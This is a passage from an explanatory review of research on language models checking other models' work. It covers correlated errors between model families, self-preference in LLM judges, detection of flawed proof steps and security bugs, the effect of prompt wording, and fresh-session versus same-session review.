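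This explanation is still a hypothesis, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and the four families differ in many ways besides how often they use such words. If it is right, self-review should add little for most current frontier models, because they also reason at length before answering. Older findings that models improve by checking their own work would then be a poor guide to these models.

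### Why mathematics gains more than recall

Review helped most on the two mathematics sets, on Sudoku and on 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must find true-or-false values that make every clause of a formula true. It helped less on general and scientific knowledge, common sense and matrix multiplication.

Lu and colleagues used 3SAT formulas with two to eight clauses, which a reviewer can easily check by filling in the proposed values and reading through the clauses. Mathematical answers can also be checked this way to some extent, since a reviewer can put a solution back into the equation or redo a line of arithmetic. But if a model answers "Vienna" when asked where two countries signed a treaty, a reviewer can't tell from the answer itself whether it is right. A reviewer that learned the same false fact from similar text as the model that wrote the answer will accept it.

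Review by another model, whether from the same family or a different one, helped more on tasks that the generators solved more often. The benefit of self-review was not related to how often the generators solved a task.

### Different models choose the same wrong answers

A reviewer from another family helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes, using the published answers of 349 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among the 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random.

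Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so the differences between pairs of models are more informative. In the 349-model collection, when both models were wrong, they agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and about 8 points more often if they had the same underlying architecture. In the 71-model collection, sharing a company added only 2 points, while agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

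Two strong models from different companies can share more mistakes than two mediocre models from the same company. A model's developer can also be a poor guide in individual cases. A model from Google and one from Writer, another developer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also estimated the effect on review by marking each model's answers against a judge model's own answers. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, particularly those from the judge's company. No model read and assessed a solution in that calculation, so it describes a reviewer that only compares answers with its own.

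In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged other models' free-text answers without seeing the answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

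Their measure of similarity avoids the main weakness of embeddings by subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, because both will usually be correct. Goel and colleagues therefore used a similarity score that rises only when models agree more than expected, and that counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. After controlling for the accuracy of the models being judged, they found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) likewise links shared failures to overly generous judging, including among models with no common lineage.

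### How much of self-preference is favouritism

Other studies examine whether models favour their own output when they compare two answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that this preference grew with a model's ability to recognise its own text. That suggests models favour answers because they wrote them, which would be a different problem from failing to see the mistakes in them.

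A strong model should often prefer its own answer, because that answer is often better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used mathematics, factual questions and short programs, where answers can be checked. In mathematics comparisons where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to prefer their own answer more often. This trend was weaker for programs, though large models still preferred their own faulty code over correct code in roughly 50% to 75% of cases. Models preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before judging.

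A model that got a problem wrong is also likely to misjudge other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated this from favouritism towards the model's own answers by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. If the judge supports the replacement just as strongly, its preference doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

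Across 37,448 comparisons, about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared under this control. On the summaries used in the 2024 work, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured their own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior ones. The remaining self-preference was concentrated in larger models. On 45 programming problems that Qwen2.5-72B had failed, it assigned an average probability of 26% to its own faulty program being the better one, 10 percentage points more than for another model's faulty program. The size of this gap is uncertain because the sample is small.

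The 90% figure means that authorship explains little of the bias, but the judge still chose wrong answers. A team that replaced a model's name or disguised its style would do little about errors that the judge can't detect, whoever made them.

### Whether similarity causes the missed errors

Similar models might miss each other's errors because they make the same mistakes, or because both are strong and make only errors that are hard to catch. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating these explanations. Six small open models answered questions about medical images. Each then reviewed wrong answers from all six in a fresh session, without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each reviewer was in general and how hard each answering model's errors were for all reviewers to catch.

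All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors from other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a reviewer that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 89% of its own. Generator strength therefore can't fully explain the difference, at least for these models and questions.

The researchers then asked each model to answer the question again without seeing its earlier answer. In 79% of the cases where a model had been wrong, it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. This suggests that the models were repeating a mistake more than favoring their own answers or being swayed by the proposed answer. The common advice to have a reviewer solve the problem independently before judging may therefore not help much when the reviewer is the same model.

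Jin and colleagues got somewhat better results with a narrower question. They had the model identify one visual detail that would decide between its answer and a rival answer, then look for that detail without being told which answer it supported. This overturned 24% of the wrongly accepted answers, but also 12% of the rightly accepted ones. The model could therefore detect some of the errors it had missed when simply asked to check the answer.

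Models from different families can make the same mistakes because they follow the same conventions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families on 198 difficult science questions and 530 mathematics problems. All four gave the same wrong answer to six science questions and to none of the mathematics problems. In one case, all four gave a reaction's energy per mole, as chemists usually do, but the answer key gave it per gram. In another, they identified the right molecule but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure. A reviewer model that follows the same conventions is unlikely to flag either answer.

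Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a shared tendency of this kind in nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. About half of those errors were "contradiction" verdicts, although only 16.5% of the items were contradictions.

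The size of the loss follows from the average correlation between the judges' errors, r. A panel of k judges holds about as much independent information as

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2. Kohli estimates that differences in difficulty explain only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on this task, so the judges were failing together on more than just the hard items.

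These studies support shared mistakes as the cause more strongly than favouritism. They don't prove it, because none of them varies how similar two models are while keeping everything else fixed.

### Frontier models in 2026

The models in Lu and colleagues' study are small by current standards, and accurate models tend to share errors, so it is unclear whether an outside reviewer still helps at the frontier. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as judges with independent errors would.

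Choosing a model from another developer made no visible difference to error correlation, which averaged 0.42 between frontier models from different developers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the results for these pairs. Hossain and colleagues do not identify the cause. When they trained three small models on preferences, a common step in making frontier models, the correlation fell slightly.

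Faulty reference labels could account for much of the 0.56 correlation between frontier models' errors. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently errs on 4% of the pairs. Each judge then appears to be about 92% accurate. The judges are usually all marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs, so their measured errors have a correlation of about 0.46 even though their real errors are unrelated. A weak judge that errs on a third of the pairs would have a correlation of only about 0.09 with them, which is close to the 0.07 the study measured between frontier models and weaker open ones. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed their results, but they report this for ten weaker judges, whose own errors far outnumber the bad labels. None of this shows that the labels are wrong, but 0.56 may overstate how strongly frontier models'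 real errors are correlated.

A test closer to software suggests the opposite. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview check whether AI agents had met lists of requirements. On average, the models' errors overlapped by only 20.6% on coding tasks and 16.1% on research tasks. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding tasks, for instance by treating optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

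The overlap expected by chance depends on how often the judges err, so low overlap alone doesn't show that their errors are independent. If two judges err independently on 10% of items each, both will be wrong on about 5% of the items that at least one gets wrong. If each errs on a third of the items, that share rises to 20%. The contrast between strict and lenient judges is still useful to a team whose generator tends to skip steps. GPT-5.4 would be the more promising reviewer for that fault, whoever developed the generator.

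Reviewers chosen only because they make different errors may be less accurate. The weaker open models in Hossain and colleagues' study shared few errors with the frontier models but were right only about 66% of the time. Adding five of them to six frontier judges doubled the estimated amount of independent information, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%. A majority vote of just the three frontier judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was right more often (93.3%), even though their errors were correlated.

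## Finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning or a proof

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but crossing out both twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2. A test that checks only the final answer would pass the first solution, so a reviewer has to examine the steps to catch the mistake.

A reviewer has to check the steps of a proof, because the problem already states the conclusion and every attempt ends with it. Software often needs the same kind of check, because a program can give the right output in every tested case while relying on an assumption that fails in others.

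### Rejecting a proof and locating its error

*FaithSieve* (2026) gives a common definition of the task. A proof is a list of steps s₁, …, sₙ, and the reviewer must return either "correct" or the number k of the first step that makes the proof unreliable. Under binary accuracy, rejecting a flawed proof counts as correct whatever the reason, while exact accuracy also requires the right k. If a proof fails at step 4 and the reviewer first objects to step 7, the answer counts as correct under binary accuracy but not under exact accuracy.

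*Hard2Verify* shows how much these two measures can differ. Its annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, marked all 1,860 steps in 200 olympiad solutions. Reviewer models then labelled the same steps. The table below gives each reviewer's score on both measures. The last column is calculated from the paper's averages.

| Reviewer | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | First error correctly located |
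|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 80% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 77% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% | 24% |

GPT-5 rejected nearly all the flawed solutions, but in about a quarter of them it first objected to the wrong step. Counting only exact matches is strict, since an objection one step too late may still lead a human reader to the error. Even so, a team that recorded only whether GPT-5 rejected each solution would overestimate how often it had found the error.

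*Hard2Verify* scores every step separately and counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error. Its flawed solutions contain about five wrong steps on average, so a reviewer that finds the first error and follows its consequences gets credit several times for one discovery.

The first error may also be harmless, so experts in *AdvancedMathBench* read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from slips that a small correction would fix. Reviewer models judged 888 proofs written by other models and explained their verdicts. Another model then compared the explanations with the experts' notes. When a rejection counted only if its explanation was right, the average detection rate fell by 12.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, it fell from 73% to 55%.

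### Omissions are harder to find than contradictions

In the prime-number problem described earlier, the reviewer accepted a solution that left out one case. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether omissions are generally harder to catch than other errors. The study used 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text. GPT-4V wrote a step-by-step argument for a verdict on each one, and the researchers checked that the arguments were sound.

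They then altered a sentence that mattered to the verdict, in one of three ways. For an omission, they deleted the sentence and smoothed the surrounding text. For a contradiction, they rewrote it to negate its main claim, so that it conflicted with the rest of the argument. For an invention, they added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the text supported. Two annotators checked a sample of 120 altered arguments and found the intended error in 95.8%.

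Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then reviewed the arguments. Depending on the model, they caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions, 50% to 88% of the inventions and 30% to 68% of the omissions. People also had the most trouble with omissions, which leave nothing in the text to notice. In a parallel study, 800 participants caught 69% of the contradictions, 66% of the inventions and 39% of the omissions.

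Repeating the review catches more omissions but still misses most of them. Park and colleagues ran it five times on 50 arguments with a contradiction and 50 with an omission. Every run caught all the contradictions, but a single run caught only 28.4% of the omissions on average, and the five runs together caught 42%. Five runs would have caught about 81% if every omission had the same 28.4% chance of being caught each time.

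Moral arguments may exaggerate the problem, because a reader who finds a premise obvious won't regard leaving it out as an error. Missing cases in a proof are less debatable, but reviewers overlook them too. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 split an olympiad problem into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, a reviewer model from ByteDance, accepted the step. It also accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then treated it as true in general.

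### The wording of the request can matter more than the model

Park and colleagues also varied the instructions. In the generic prompt, they asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. In a second prompt, they defined the three types of error and asked which, if any, was present. In a third, they also told the reviewer to check whether a necessary premise was missing.

| Prompt | False alarms | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Inventions caught |
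|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| List of error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Aimed at omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

The reviewer found at least three quarters of the contradictions and inventions with every prompt, although listing the error types helped. Detection of omissions depended heavily on the prompt's wording, and listing the error types raised it by 48 points without adding false alarms. The third prompt raised it by another 11 points but made the reviewer object to half of the sound arguments.

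Suppose 100 of 1,000 arguments lack a necessary premise and the other 900 are sound. A reviewer given the list of error types would catch 79 of the omissions and raise 180 false alarms. With the prompt aimed at omissions, it would catch 90 and raise 450 false alarms, which is about 25 more false alarms for each extra omission caught. That many false alarms may be acceptable for a safety-critical proof that an expert will read anyway, but they would make routine code review unusable.

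These results weaken any comparison of models that uses a single prompt. With the generic prompt, the best and worst of the six models were 38 points apart on omissions, less than the 48 points that a better prompt added. A model with a low score may be a poor reviewer, or it may need to be told what to look for.

The ranking of models can also change with the prompt. *Hard2Verify* asked for the first error either directly or by having the reviewer label every step. Its summary score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of sound work accepted. With the direct question, o4-mini scored 57.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5. With step-by-step labelling, o4-mini fell to 53.4 and Gemini rose to 62.8.

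A fairer comparison would try several prompts on each model, choose each model's best prompt using a separate set of examples, and report false alarms along with detection. Even this comparison would be limited because, as Park and colleagues point out, a list of error types helps most when its writer already suspects the right type, and the errors that most need catching may be ones nobody expected.

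Strict instructions can also make a reviewer less accurate. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models three prompts for judging olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. The prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking made models reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3%, the largest fall in the study.

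Naik and colleagues also looked at how reviewers come to accept flawed proofs. Sometimes the reviewer repeats the faulty reasoning and approves it. Other times it fills in a missing justification and then approves the proof as if the author had included that justification. In one prompt, the researchers made use of this second tendency by instructing the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repair.

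gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, found the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs under at least one of twelve such prompts. With the strictest prompt alone, it found 108. However, up to 37.3% of correct proofs were wrongly rejected under individual prompts, so the researchers built a separate voting scheme that accepts a proof if it passes at least eight of twelve reviews. On one set of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models.

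Naik and colleagues conclude that checking these proofs doesn't require a frontier model. But they report the voting scheme only for the open models, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the ordinary prompts. So a small model with tuned instructions and twelve attempts can match a frontier model that has neither, but the frontier models might also have improved with both.

### Correct verdicts on vulnerable code, for the wrong reasons

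When a model reviews code for security flaws, its explanation tells the programmer what to fix. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) studied such explanations for C and C++ functions. In one example, a function removes an entry from a cache, releases the entry's memory and then writes the entry's name to a log, which is a serious error because it uses memory that has already been released. A model correctly called the function vulnerable but placed the fault several lines too early, because an outdated comment suggested that the memory had been released by then. A programmer who followed this explanation would change a harmless line and leave the real flaw in place. A second model, asked to check the explanation, was misled by the same comment.

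Two security experts examined explanations from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 for 64 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and its repaired version. The models correctly judged whether a function was vulnerable 46% to 60% of the time, but they named the right type of vulnerability in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. They called both versions vulnerable in 33% to 58% of the pairs.

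In a larger test, Hu and colleagues had six models record their reasoning in a fixed form that listed the variables, the memory operations, the order of events and the verdict. Their tool, VERA, then checked each record for mismatches with the code and for internal contradictions, mostly by mechanical checks. It found faults in the reasoning about as often when the verdict was correct as when it was incorrect.

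| Fault in the reasoning | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| Gap in the sequence of events | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong effect or order of memory operations | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict inconsistent with the model's own findings | 64% | 59% |

These models were probably guessing much of the time, which would explain why the columns are so similar. Half of the functions in such pairs are vulnerable, so a model that could classify 20% of them and guessed at random on the rest would be right 60% of the time. Two thirds of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses, and there would be little reason to expect better reasoning behind those. A reviewer with 95% accuracy might show a much larger difference between the columns.

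VERA's standard is also strict. Leaving one relevant variable out of the record counts as a fault, even if the omission did not affect the verdict. Hu and colleagues report that a language model reading free-text explanations missed 87% of the errors VERA flagged, but they assumed those flags were correct, without human labels to confirm them.

The six models had different weaknesses. Gemma 4 got memory operations wrong in 23% of its records, compared with 43% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 47% for Qwen 3.8. But in 34% of its records, Gemma referred to an execution path it had never defined, compared with 18% for Sonnet and 13% for Qwen. An overall accuracy score doesn't show these differences, which could matter to a team whose code is prone to one kind of fault.

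Hu and colleagues also planted faults in sound records to test three models as judges of the reasoning. The detection rates below are for records about use-after-free bugs.

| Planted fault | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step added to or dropped from the sequence | 16% | 73% | 100% |
| Memory operations in the wrong order | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Verdict that contradicts the findings | 100% | 75% | 100% |

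GPT-4.1 caught contradictions much more easily than gaps, the same pattern Park and colleagues found. It was better than DeepSeek-V3 at spotting contradictions but far worse at the other two faults, so neither is simply the better judge. DeepSeek's higher detection rates on those two faults came with false-alarm rates of 35% on the first and 26% on the second. Hu and colleagues attribute Mistral's near-perfect scores to excessive flagging, but its measured false-alarm rates on the same two faults were close to zero. This measure ignores objections a judge already had to the unaltered record, so it may not detect a judge that objects to nearly everything.

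### Larger reviewers, newer reviewers and longer thinking

Older tests are a poor guide to how well current reviewers find errors in proofs. On ProcessBench, a 2024 test that mostly used problems with a single final answer, the specialised reviewer Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error. It scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify, which uses harder problems and solutions from stronger models. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 58.0 to 2.5 between the two tests.

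*Hard2Verify* covers 29 reviewers, which makes it possible to compare models by size and generation.

| Reviewer | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 57% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 95% |
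| GPT-5 | 79% | 94% |

The reviewers differ far more in the errors they miss than in the correct steps they reject. The weakest ones approve almost everything.

Model size made a modest difference within a generation. Qwen3-32B caught no more errors than Qwen3-8B, and gpt-oss-120B caught only about four percentage points more than a model a sixth of its size. The difference between generations was larger, with Qwen3-8B catching over twice as many errors as Qwen2.5-72B. But the Qwen3 models reasoned at length before answering and the Qwen2.5 models did not, so the improvement could come from newer training, longer reasoning, or both.

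Increasing a reviewer model's reasoning effort, with nothing else changed, improved its score. Moving from low to high effort raised the balanced F1 of gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9 and that of gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6, so the small model at high effort did better than the large one at low effort. GPT-5 also improved, by 12.3% of its starting score. A majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort reviews by gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement, probably because the reviews tended to miss the same errors.

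Naik and colleagues found that small open models trailed frontier models by at most about ten points in balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on flawed proofs and accuracy on valid ones. Nearly all of the difference was on flawed proofs. On average, the small models missed these 13.3 points more often, while their false alarm rate differed by only 1.1 points. The small models were also less consistent. When the researchers ran each review three times, the share of proofs that got the same verdict every time was up to 25 points lower for small models than for frontier ones. Higher reasoning effort made all the models more consistent.

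Longer thinking may eventually stop improving a model's ability to judge proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, raising GPT-5.5 from high to its highest effort increased its score for writing undergraduate-level proofs from 53.3 to 64.5, but its balanced F1 for judging whether proofs were valid stayed at 76.0.

Skill at writing proofs also doesn't guarantee skill at checking them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0 on the undergraduate problems, second only to GPT-5.5, while gpt-oss-120B scored 20.5. Yet when reviewing proofs, Opus caught 38% of the invalid ones and gpt-oss-120B caught 39%. GPT-5.5 caught 73% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught 71%, but each accepted only about 78% of valid proofs, while Opus accepted 96%. Opus may simply have been more lenient under the instructions used, and a prompt that listed likely errors might have narrowed the gap.

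The absolute rates in *AdvancedMathBench* probably understate how well these models would do on ordinary proofs, because the benchmark leaves out easy cases. It uses proofs on which a 35-billion-parameter model gave conflicting verdicts across repeated reviews. *AdvancedMathBench* also trained that model on about 2,000 expert annotations and accepted a proof only if all eight of the model's reviews accepted it. On a separate set of proofs, this specialised reviewer scored 82.1 and outperformed GPT-5.5, so training for the task can make up for a difference in general capability.

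Evidence on research mathematics is thinner. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested reviewers on 21 proofs, ten of them invalid. A standard review of the whole proof caught eight of the ten, so the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 97%. A stricter agent that checked every step failed to confirm three of the eleven valid proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tries to make reviewing easier by rewriting a proof as separate modules that the reviewer can check one at a time.

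## A fresh session or a different model: 900 reviews of planted errors

Most of the studies described so far gave the reviewer a task and an answer, without the conversation that led to the answer. In practice, the easiest way to get a review is to ask the generator in the same conversation. Opening a new session with the same model takes little more effort. If that caught as many errors as another company's model, a team would have less reason to pay for a second supplier. Song's *Cross-Context Review* compares reviews done in the same session with reviews done in a new one, and Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, adds reviewers from other companies.

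### The case for leaving the conversation behind

When a model finishes a task, its conversation may hold 50,000 tokens or more. Song argues that this material biases the model toward its earlier choices. If the model has already explained why a list can never be empty, it will probably read the code with that explanation in mind. A fresh session holds only the work and the review request, typically 5,000 tokens or less, so the reviewer has to judge the code as it stands.

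*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of commitment with simple factual questions, such as which of two latitudes belongs to a given town. The model chose an answer and could then change it, sometimes after reading advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first choice was hidden, but only 13.1% when it could see that choice. Without advice, it never changed an answer it could see. Seeing the answer gave the model no new evidence, yet its confidence was 21 percentage points higher than the evidence justified.

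Hiding the answer also had a drawback. When the advice contradicted a hidden answer, the model's confidence fell 30 points more than it should have. A fresh reviewer might likewise abandon a correct objection too easily if a comment in the code contradicts it.

When the researchers asked the model which of two numbers is even and then replaced its answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer about three quarters of the time, so it wasn't just copying what it saw. Commitment to an earlier answer should therefore matter most for errors that aren't obvious.

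### Thirty pieces of work with five errors in each

Song's material consists of ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted the errors in separate sessions. Each piece contains five errors, one of each type: a false statement, an internal contradiction, something that would fail in its intended setting, something a reader would misunderstand, and an omission. For example, a function that counts business days treats Saturday as a working day, and a script credits OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created.

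Opus reviewed the work in four ways:

- in the conversation that produced it
- in a second pass within that conversation, after a first review
- as a subagent that received the original request along with the work
- in a fresh session that received only the work

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also reviewed the pieces, both with and without the original request. Each of the ten arrangements covered all 30 pieces three times, for a total of 900 reviews.

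A program then compared the findings with the planted errors. A finding earned 3 points for naming the exact line of an error, or 1 point for a line within five of it. It earned up to 4 points for sharing keywords with the description of the error, and 1 point for naming the right type. A finding with at least 2 points counted as a match. A finding on the right line therefore counted even if it described a different problem. A correct finding with no line number needed at least a quarter of the keywords.

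Those keywords come from Korean text, but both preprints report that many of the fresh-session reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted what those reviews found.

### Ten arrangements within eleven points

The table shows the average scores from Song's follow-up, which leaves out one unreliable run and 14 failed sessions.

| Reviewer | Original request | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
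|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | No | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.6, same session | Yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
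| Opus 4.6, subagent | Yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.6, second pass in the same session | Yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

After correction for nine comparisons, only the second pass differed significantly from the fresh session. But 30 pieces of work are too few to rule out differences of several points for the other arrangements.

The scores also varied a lot from run to run. The fresh session scored 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7% in its three runs, a wider range than the gap between the best and worst arrangements in the table. Same-session review scored 25.7% and 28.6% in its two usable runs, so the fresh session was well ahead in the first run and slightly behind in the second.

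The detection rates differ more than the F1 scores. GPT-5.4 found 38% to 40% of the planted errors, while Opus found 27% in a fresh session. For a team worried mainly about missed errors, this is the most important difference in the table, though Song didn't test it for significance. Part of the difference may come from GPT-5.4 reporting more findings. Its scores imply about seven for each piece of work, while Opus averaged 4.5 in the fresh session.

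The choice of outside model seemed to matter more than the choice of session. With the original request, GPT-5.4 scored 8.3 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the fresh session scored only 1.5 points above the same session. But the gap between GPT-5.4 and Flash is also uncertain and would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Why the test may miss the benefit of a fresh session

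The small gap between the fresh session and the same session is weak evidence against the value of a fresh session, because Opus planted the errors in separate sessions and so had never argued for them in the conversation under review. The argument for a fresh session is about a programmer asking a model to find mistakes that it made, and perhaps justified, in the same conversation, which the experiment didn't test.

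Khullar and colleagues' work on code patches suggests that this matters. Models separated their working patches from their failing ones less well in the conversation where they wrote them than in a new one, and the effect shrank or vanished when someone else had written the patch. The higher ratings in the original conversation went mainly to patches that failed their tests. Even GPT-5, which reasons at length, showed this pattern with its own code.

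In their experiment, the models wrote each patch in one step, without the hours of discussion that precede many real reviews. The models also explained each score only briefly, and the researchers analysed the scores, not whether the explanations named the real defect. The result supports using a fresh session to decide whether to accept a patch, but the experiment didn't measure how many more defects a fresh reviewer would point out.

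It is also unclear how much of the original conversation Song's same-session reviewers could see. *Cross-Context Review* says they had the full history, but also that Song ran all the reviews through a tool that starts independent sessions with nothing carried over. Song kept no record of the prompts those sessions received. If the reviewers saw only part of the conversation, the same-session and fresh-session reviews were more alike than their names suggest.

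### A second look in the same conversation

Asking the model to look again in the same conversation gave the lowest score in the table. Song now treats this as the central result and concludes that a second look should take place in a fresh session. But the wording of the request may have lowered that score, because the model was instructed to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. A model that followed this instruction would leave out errors it had already reported, so its second list would score badly even if the two lists together were useful.

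Combining the lists from two reviews gives a fairer test. In the first run, a same-session review and a second pass together found 53 of the 150 planted errors, while two fresh reviews together found 64. This still favours fresh sessions, but the comparison covers only the first run, when the fresh session did unusually well. In the third run, the second pass and the fresh session had nearly the same F1.

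In the follow-up, Song cites an earlier preprint from the same series in which further rounds of review produced 62% more false positives without finding more of the errors. If a team keeps asking a reviewer for more problems, the list of reported problems will probably grow faster than the number of real ones on it.

### Code favours the same model, documents favour others

The averages combine three quite different kinds of work. The table shows F1 for each, with ten pieces of work per column.

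| Reviewer | Code | Tutorials | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | 40.7% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| Opus 4.6, same session | 37.0% | 22.3% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with the request | 37.2% | 42.1% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 without the request | 29.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without the request | 23.4% | 38.1% | 25.6% |

All six arrangements with an outside model beat all four with Opus on tutorials, but the fresh Opus session came first on code. Song suggests that the generator can interpret its own programming patterns, while an outside model applies different expectations to a document. Song recommends using the same model to review code and an outside model to review documentation.

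The recommendation for code depends on how much a team minds false alarms. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the errors planted in code than the fresh Opus session did, 40.0% against 36.7%. It scored lower on F1 because only 35.6% of its findings matched a planted error, against 46.9% for Opus. Song did not check whether the unmatched findings were real bugs, and some of them may have been.

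The result for tutorials looks more reliable. Reviewing in English could have lowered the fresh session's score, but *Cross-Context Review* reports that the same-session reviews were in Korean, and those did no better. False beliefs may be part of the explanation, since a tutorial contains many claims about tools and commands, and a model is likely to repeat a false belief when it checks its own claims. They can't be the whole explanation, because Opus planted these errors deliberately.

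An outside reviewer's knowledge has gaps too. Song sorted the outside models' false positives by keyword and attributed 9.4% of them to such gaps. In most of these cases, the reviewer reported that a feature or tool connected with the generator did not exist. A reviewer that predates a library's latest release may similarly flag a valid call as an error.

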